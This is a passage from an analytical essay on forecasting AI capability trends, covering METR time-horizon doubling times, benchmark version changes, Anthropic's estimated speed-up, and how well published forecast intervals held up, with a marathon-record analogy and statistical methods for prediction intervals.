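Adding the S-curve would change the answer more drastically. If the horizon almost never reaches 125 years on that curve, giving it any weight above 2.5% leaves the 95% interval with no upper end. When the data barely separate the shapes, the weights come mostly from the analyst. As Moss puts it, "Your priors rule here." Averaging makes those priors explicit, but it cannot account for a shape the analyst left out.

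### When the ruler changes

A trend can also appear to bend because testers changed the test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons of seven systems that METR had scored on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task set. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, leaving doubling times unchanged. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, and stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when Costa left out any one system.

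With a slope of 1.21, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. This would shorten the old doubling time of 165 days to 137 days with no change in the systems. METR's measured doubling time fell to 131 days, so the new tasks could account for most of the difference. An analyst who used old scores for early systems and new scores for recent ones would see an apparent speed-up of about a fifth where the two sets of scores meet.

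The new version may well be more accurate, in which case the old one understated the pace. Seven systems provide little evidence about this. Costa calculates that with a link this small, a departure from a slope of 1 must be about 25% to have an 80% chance of being detected, and that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 shared systems. The fit also treats the old scores as exact, but random errors in them flatten a fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper than 1.21.

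Whether a new test stretches the scale can also depend on the units. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of percentages. The ECI depends on shared systems in the same way.

Joining METR's November 2026 chart to the older series will require another such link. Costa also found that METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in a record of public evidence on AI progress, so several analyses that agree about an acceleration may be using the same measurements.

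### Did Anthropic's progress double in speed?

In November 2026 METR published its assessment of the pace of progress inside Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and could include systems that Anthropic had not released. The measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for the speed-up since October 2025:

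| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's systems, best estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range over other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Systems from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3–3 |

The comparison period for METR's overall conclusion is March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval assumes one method of analysis, so it excludes the 1.1 at the bottom of the range and the 1.4 for all developers. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that allows for more. At a previous pace of about 15 points a year, METR's range corresponds to 20 to 46 points a year.

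The shape of this trend is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public systems alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace. Including the unreleased systems raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and a jump alone no longer fits.

A jump with a smaller change in pace still fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and it matched the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased systems share dates with public ones, and took them to be other versions of the same systems. If so, they add less evidence than two separate systems would.

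A different objection is that the companies sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's systems but not in Anthropic's, which had their own break about a year later. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, so the pace of the overall frontier did not double twice. On this account, Anthropic may have adopted large-scale use of the training methods behind reasoning systems later than OpenAI did.

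The figure for all developers is lower, as one would expect if one company were catching up. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that could settle the question.

The forecast depends on why the pace increased. If a new training method raised it once, the natural forecast is a steeper straight line, at about 29 points a year on METR's fit. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each gain could speed up the next, and the curve would keep steepening. Cotra (2026), who did not take part in METR's assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress reaches superintelligence within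 a year.

Moss had already fitted METR's horizons with a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed before fitting, so the data through GPT-5.2 contained almost no information about it.

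## Did published intervals contain what happened next?

Once the forecast dates have passed, anyone can test the coverage of forecast intervals by checking whether each interval, exactly as published, contained the later value.

The comparison should use the interval as first published, because refitting with newer data corrects old forecasts without anyone noticing. Epoch AI refits its estimates, for example, so today's table doesn't show what an analyst saw in 2025. The later value also has its own error. A new doubling time from METR is another estimate, so it can fall outside the old interval even if that interval contains the true value.

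Coverage is hard to judge from a few forecasts. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, there is still a 38% chance that at least nine of ten independent intervals will contain it, compared with 91% if true coverage is 95%. Even if every interval contains the outcome, it takes 59 forecasts to conclude at the 5% significance level that coverage is above 95%.

Forecasts of AI progress are not independent either. Two one-year forecasts issued three months apart share nine of their twelve months, so if errors build up like a random walk, they have a correlation of 0.75. Forecasts by different people for the same year depend on nearly all the same events. A single surprise makes them all miss, so ten misses may come from only one event.

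### METR's doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from March 2025, estimated the doubling time of the time horizon at 212 days, or about seven months. In January 2026, METR published results from its old and new task sets side by side.

| Published | Task set | Systems released | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 171–249 |
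| January 2026 | Version 1.0 | From 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.0 | From 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| January 2026 | Version 1.1 | From 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |

Faisal, citing The Information, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, down from roughly four months on the earlier chart. The natural comparison is therefore with the 131 days in version 1.1.

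Each interval contains the next comparable estimate, but two do so only narrowly. The 196-day estimate is comfortably inside the March 2025 interval. The version 1.1 estimate of 131 days is inside the version 1.0 interval of 129–211 days by two days, and November's estimate of 110 days is inside the version 1.1 interval by about three. No interval contains the estimate two steps later. The 110 days is well outside the version 1.0 interval, and both 131 and 110 are outside the March 2025 interval. The March 2025 interval describes the average pace since 2019, so later systems cannot refute it, but it would be a mistake to read it as a range for the future pace.

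The new estimate should also have been more likely to fall inside the old interval than the 95% suggests, because METR's intervals describe how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of version 1.1's 228 tasks came from the old set, some of them revised. Among individual systems, METR lists horizons under both versions for seven, and six had a new horizon inside the old interval. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

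Part of the fall in doubling time from 212 days to 110 does not reflect faster progress. On a logarithmic scale, about 35% of the fall comes from the step between the two task sets, which covers the same period and adds no new systems. This step reflects the stretching of the scale that Costa measured, plus some noise and a slightly different list of systems. Another 26% comes from starting the line in 2023 instead of 2019, and 12% comes from the new systems of 2025, scored on the old tasks. The remaining 27% came in November 2026 with both new systems and new tasks, and the doubling times alone cannot separate their effects.

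There is evidence that the pace changed while the tasks stayed fixed. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Over the following year, the acceleration in horizons looks mild. On version 1.1, the longest horizon rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November, doubling every 113 days. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of "about a week" means a 40-hour working week, the longest horizon then doubled every 97 days until September 2026. Reading it as 35 or 45 hours gives 104 or 92 days. METR found a much larger acceleration at Anthropic, where the pace nearly doubled on a benchmark index, but this concerns one company, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence behind its assessment has several plausible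 interpretations.

### What the 2025 trend implied for 2026

An analyst in March 2025 could have extended Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about 50 minutes, at the pace of growth METR estimated, to 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the result, along with the same calculation starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Implied horizon in September 2026 |
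|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 minutes | 212 days (171–249) | 5.1 hours (3.9–7.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 196 days (162–223) | 14.5 hours (12.9–17.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 131 days (107–161) | 24 hours (18–33) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | 89 days, the version 1.1 figure since 2024 | 48 hours |

The measured 40 hours is nearly eight times what the March 2025 trend implied, and it lies above every range in the table. Changes to the tasks cannot explain a gap that large, because the move to version 1.1 raised the horizons of recent systems by only 7% to 55%. The forecast from the shortest window came closest, but few analysts would have trusted it over the longer record, because that window had the fewest systems and METR gave no interval for it.

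METR's paper also extrapolated that horizons would reach one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That is just over two doublings from 40 hours, which would take until about April 2027 at 110 days per doubling. Even at the 2019–2025 average of 212 days per doubling, horizons would reach a month in November 2027, about a year before the range begins. The forecast can now be right only if progress slows to well below that average, or if a later test gives much lower horizons.

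### People's forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

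In early December, the measured value is about 40 hours, which is the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. That is an unremarkable outcome, and the March guess now looks like the larger error, though a few weeks remain. But Cotra's later view suggests the January range was narrow. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the January median and 80th percentile, gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours, and Cotra considered that more likely than not before the winter was over. If one new system can move a forecaster that far, the January distribution left out most of the uncertainty about the pace of progress.

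The same set of January forecasts had a median of 169 for the highest ECI at the end of 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 with seven weeks left in the year. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark. A forecaster who lowered their 2026 forecasts to correct for this would have done worse.

Cotra also made ten yes-or-no forecasts for the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August, with AI systems doing much of the scoring. Ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would get exactly four of five right 41% of the time, and one whose 80% forecasts came true only 60% of the time would still get at least four right about one time in three.

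Groups of forecasters also mostly underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, forecasters expected 62% and AI systems reached 82%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60%. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, then revised it to 72.6% after the year ended, which doubled the forecasters' error.

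Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts up to October. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts were closer but still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have worked well to assume that events they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd's own extrapolations were also too slow, though many readers had thought them credulous. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and AI systems reached 94% by September. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in the meantime, which raised scores somewhat, but by far less than 60 points.

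Some forecasts did run too fast. ryan_greenblatt had thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 plausible, but METR's figure for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 18 minutes. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described AI systems automating AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The figure depends on the averaging method, and taking every prediction separately had already given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Yet Mowshowitz puts the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, so a forecast can be too fast in some parts and too slow in others.

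Nearly all of these checks come from the same two years and the same few companies' releases. They are good evidence that most people underestimated AI progress in this period, but much weaker evidence that people generally underestimate it. They also can't show how often anyone's 90% intervals would contain the outcome.

### The two-hour marathon

Forecasters of athletics records face a similar problem, but their data are measured much more precisely. In *A Statistical Timetable for the Sub-2-Hour Marathon* (2019), the economist Simon Angus fitted the men's world records since 1950 with a curve that levels off. He argued that a date without a probability is nearly meaningless, because a forecaster can name almost any year by choosing the odds. At odds of one in ten, he estimated that the first official marathon under two hours would be run in May 2032 and that the fastest time a man would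 ever run was 1:58:05.

Eliud Kipchoge ran a marathon in 1:59:40 in Vienna in October 2019, but it did not count as a record because he had rotating pacemakers. Sawe ran the first official marathon under two hours in London in April 2026. Angus's fitted curve did not reach a 10% probability of such a run until six years after that, so the probability by April 2026 must have been below 10%.

One such event doesn't refute the method, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a one-in-ten chance should happen about a tenth of the time. The *Significance* forecast was also too slow, but both forecasts missed the same race, probably for the same reason, so the second miss adds little evidence.

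Much of the error came from assuming that improvement would level off. Between Paul Tergat's 2:04:55 in September 2003 and Kipchoge's 2:01:39 in September 2018, the record fell by an average of 13 seconds a year. A straight line at that pace reaches two hours in April 2026, the month the record actually did. The exact match is partly luck, since a line from the 1988 record of 2:06:50 reaches two hours in 2028, but both lines were more accurate than the curve that leveled off.

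### Intervals that would have been wide enough

The usual interval for a trend line describes where the line is. Individual results scatter around the line, so a forecast needs a prediction interval. If *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals, *n* the number of points, and *t̄* their mean date, the standard error of a forecast for date *t* is

*s* √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²).

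The confidence interval for the line leaves out the first 1 under the square root in the prediction interval's formula, which accounts for the scatter of individual records around the line. A prediction interval requires only one more assumption than the line does, that the scatter will stay the same in future.

Even this assumes that the slope never changes. A random walk with drift allows for more uncertainty, because a surprise in one step carries into all later years. If the steps have variance σ² per year, the variance of a forecast *h* years ahead, after *T* years of data, is σ²*h*(1 + *h*/*T*). The *h*/*T* term accounts for error in the estimated average pace.

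As a small test, the table compares 95% intervals based on the nine records in the worked series up to the end of 2025 with what followed. It uses refitted scores rather than those an analyst would have seen at the time, which slightly favours the forecasts.

| Date | Best score | Line | Interval for the line | Prediction interval | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 156.2 | ±1.8 | ±3.2 | 157.3 ± 5.1 |
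| 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 157.2 | ±1.9 | ±3.3 | 158.5 ± 6.4 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 | ±2.2 | ±3.5 | 160.5 ± 8.4 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 160.7 | ±2.5 | ±3.6 | 162.4 ± 10.1 |
| 9 Nov 2026 | 174 | 166.2 | ±3.3 | ±4.3 | 168.6 ± 15.3 |

The outcome fell outside the interval for the line twice, outside the prediction interval once and never outside the random walk's interval. But the random walk's interval for November is more than 30 points wide, which is over two years of progress at the old pace. A forecaster can always get full coverage by making intervals wide enough, so statisticians also score width. For a 95% interval, the interval score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Up to June, the average scores were 9.5 for the line, 6.8 for the prediction interval and 14.9 for the random walk. Adding November changes them to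 45, 36 and 18, so the random walk goes from the worst score to the best because of one observation.

Letting the slope drift widens long forecasts further. If the slope changes randomly with a standard deviation of *q* over a year, the drift adds *q*²*h*³/3 to the variance of a forecast *h* years ahead. Doubling the lead time therefore multiplies this part of the standard deviation by 2.8. With *q* at 6 ECI points a year, it is 3.5 points after one year and 9.8 after two. The slope can drift up or down. One analyst who measured a doubling time of 3.5 months in early 2026 still expected it to return to seven months by the end of 2027.

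Estimating *q* is difficult because it requires seeing the slope change several times. The ECI's slope has clearly changed once since 2021, and perhaps twice. With two changes, a 95% interval for *q* runs from about half the estimate to six times it. AI data can show that the slope changes, but any estimate of how much depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from past forecasting errors, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a statistical model. The analyst sorts the absolute values of *n* past errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the half-width of a 90% interval. The interval then has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome, whatever the distribution of the errors, provided that the next error is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally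 likely. A 90% interval requires at least nine past errors, and a 95% interval requires at least 19.

The worked series gives exactly nine forecast errors if an analyst fits a line to the first four records, predicts the fifth, adds it, predicts the sixth, and so on. The largest error is 2.3 points. Using it as the margin gives an interval of 165.3 ± 2.3 for September 2026, which contains GPT-6 Astra's 166. The interval for November is 167.9 ± 2.3, far below Fable 5.2's 174. The past errors came from forecasts about seven weeks ahead on average, while November was five months after the last record in the series. The errors also aren't exchangeable, since the first four forecasts were too high by 1.1 points on average and the last five too low by 1.1, as one would expect when the pace is rising.

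Calibrating one-year forecasts requires errors from past one-year forecasts. Collecting errors from nine non-overlapping forecasts takes nine years. Overlapping forecasts provide more errors but not much more information.

Gibbs and Candès adapted the method to changing conditions in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each outcome, the procedure widens the next interval if the last one missed and narrows it slightly if the last one hit:

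αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − *e*ₜ),

where α is the miss rate the analyst wants, αₜ the rate used to set the interval at step *t*, *e*ₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. This needs no exchangeability. For any sequence of outcomes, with γ = 0.05 and a starting rate of 10%, the share of misses after *T* forecasts is within 19/*T* of 10%. For a ten-forecast series the guarantee is empty, and bringing the share within 5 points takes 380 forecasts. The guarantee is also an average over time, so it allows the procedure to miss a jump and make up for it with wide intervals later. Weather services and electricity grids collect 380 outcomes in about a year. The ECI, at one record every 53 days, would need 55 years.

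The remaining option is to calibrate on forecast errors from other technologies. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) applied a random walk with drift to the costs of 53 technologies and made forecasts from past dates. After they divided each error by the technology's own volatility and adjusted for the lead time, the errors from different technologies followed nearly the same distribution. An analyst could use that distribution to set the width of AI forecast intervals, estimating only the volatility from the AI series. This gets around the shortage of AI data by assuming that large errors, relative to a technology's usual variation, are about as common for AI as they were for solar panels and transistors. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, that is the assumption most likely to fail.
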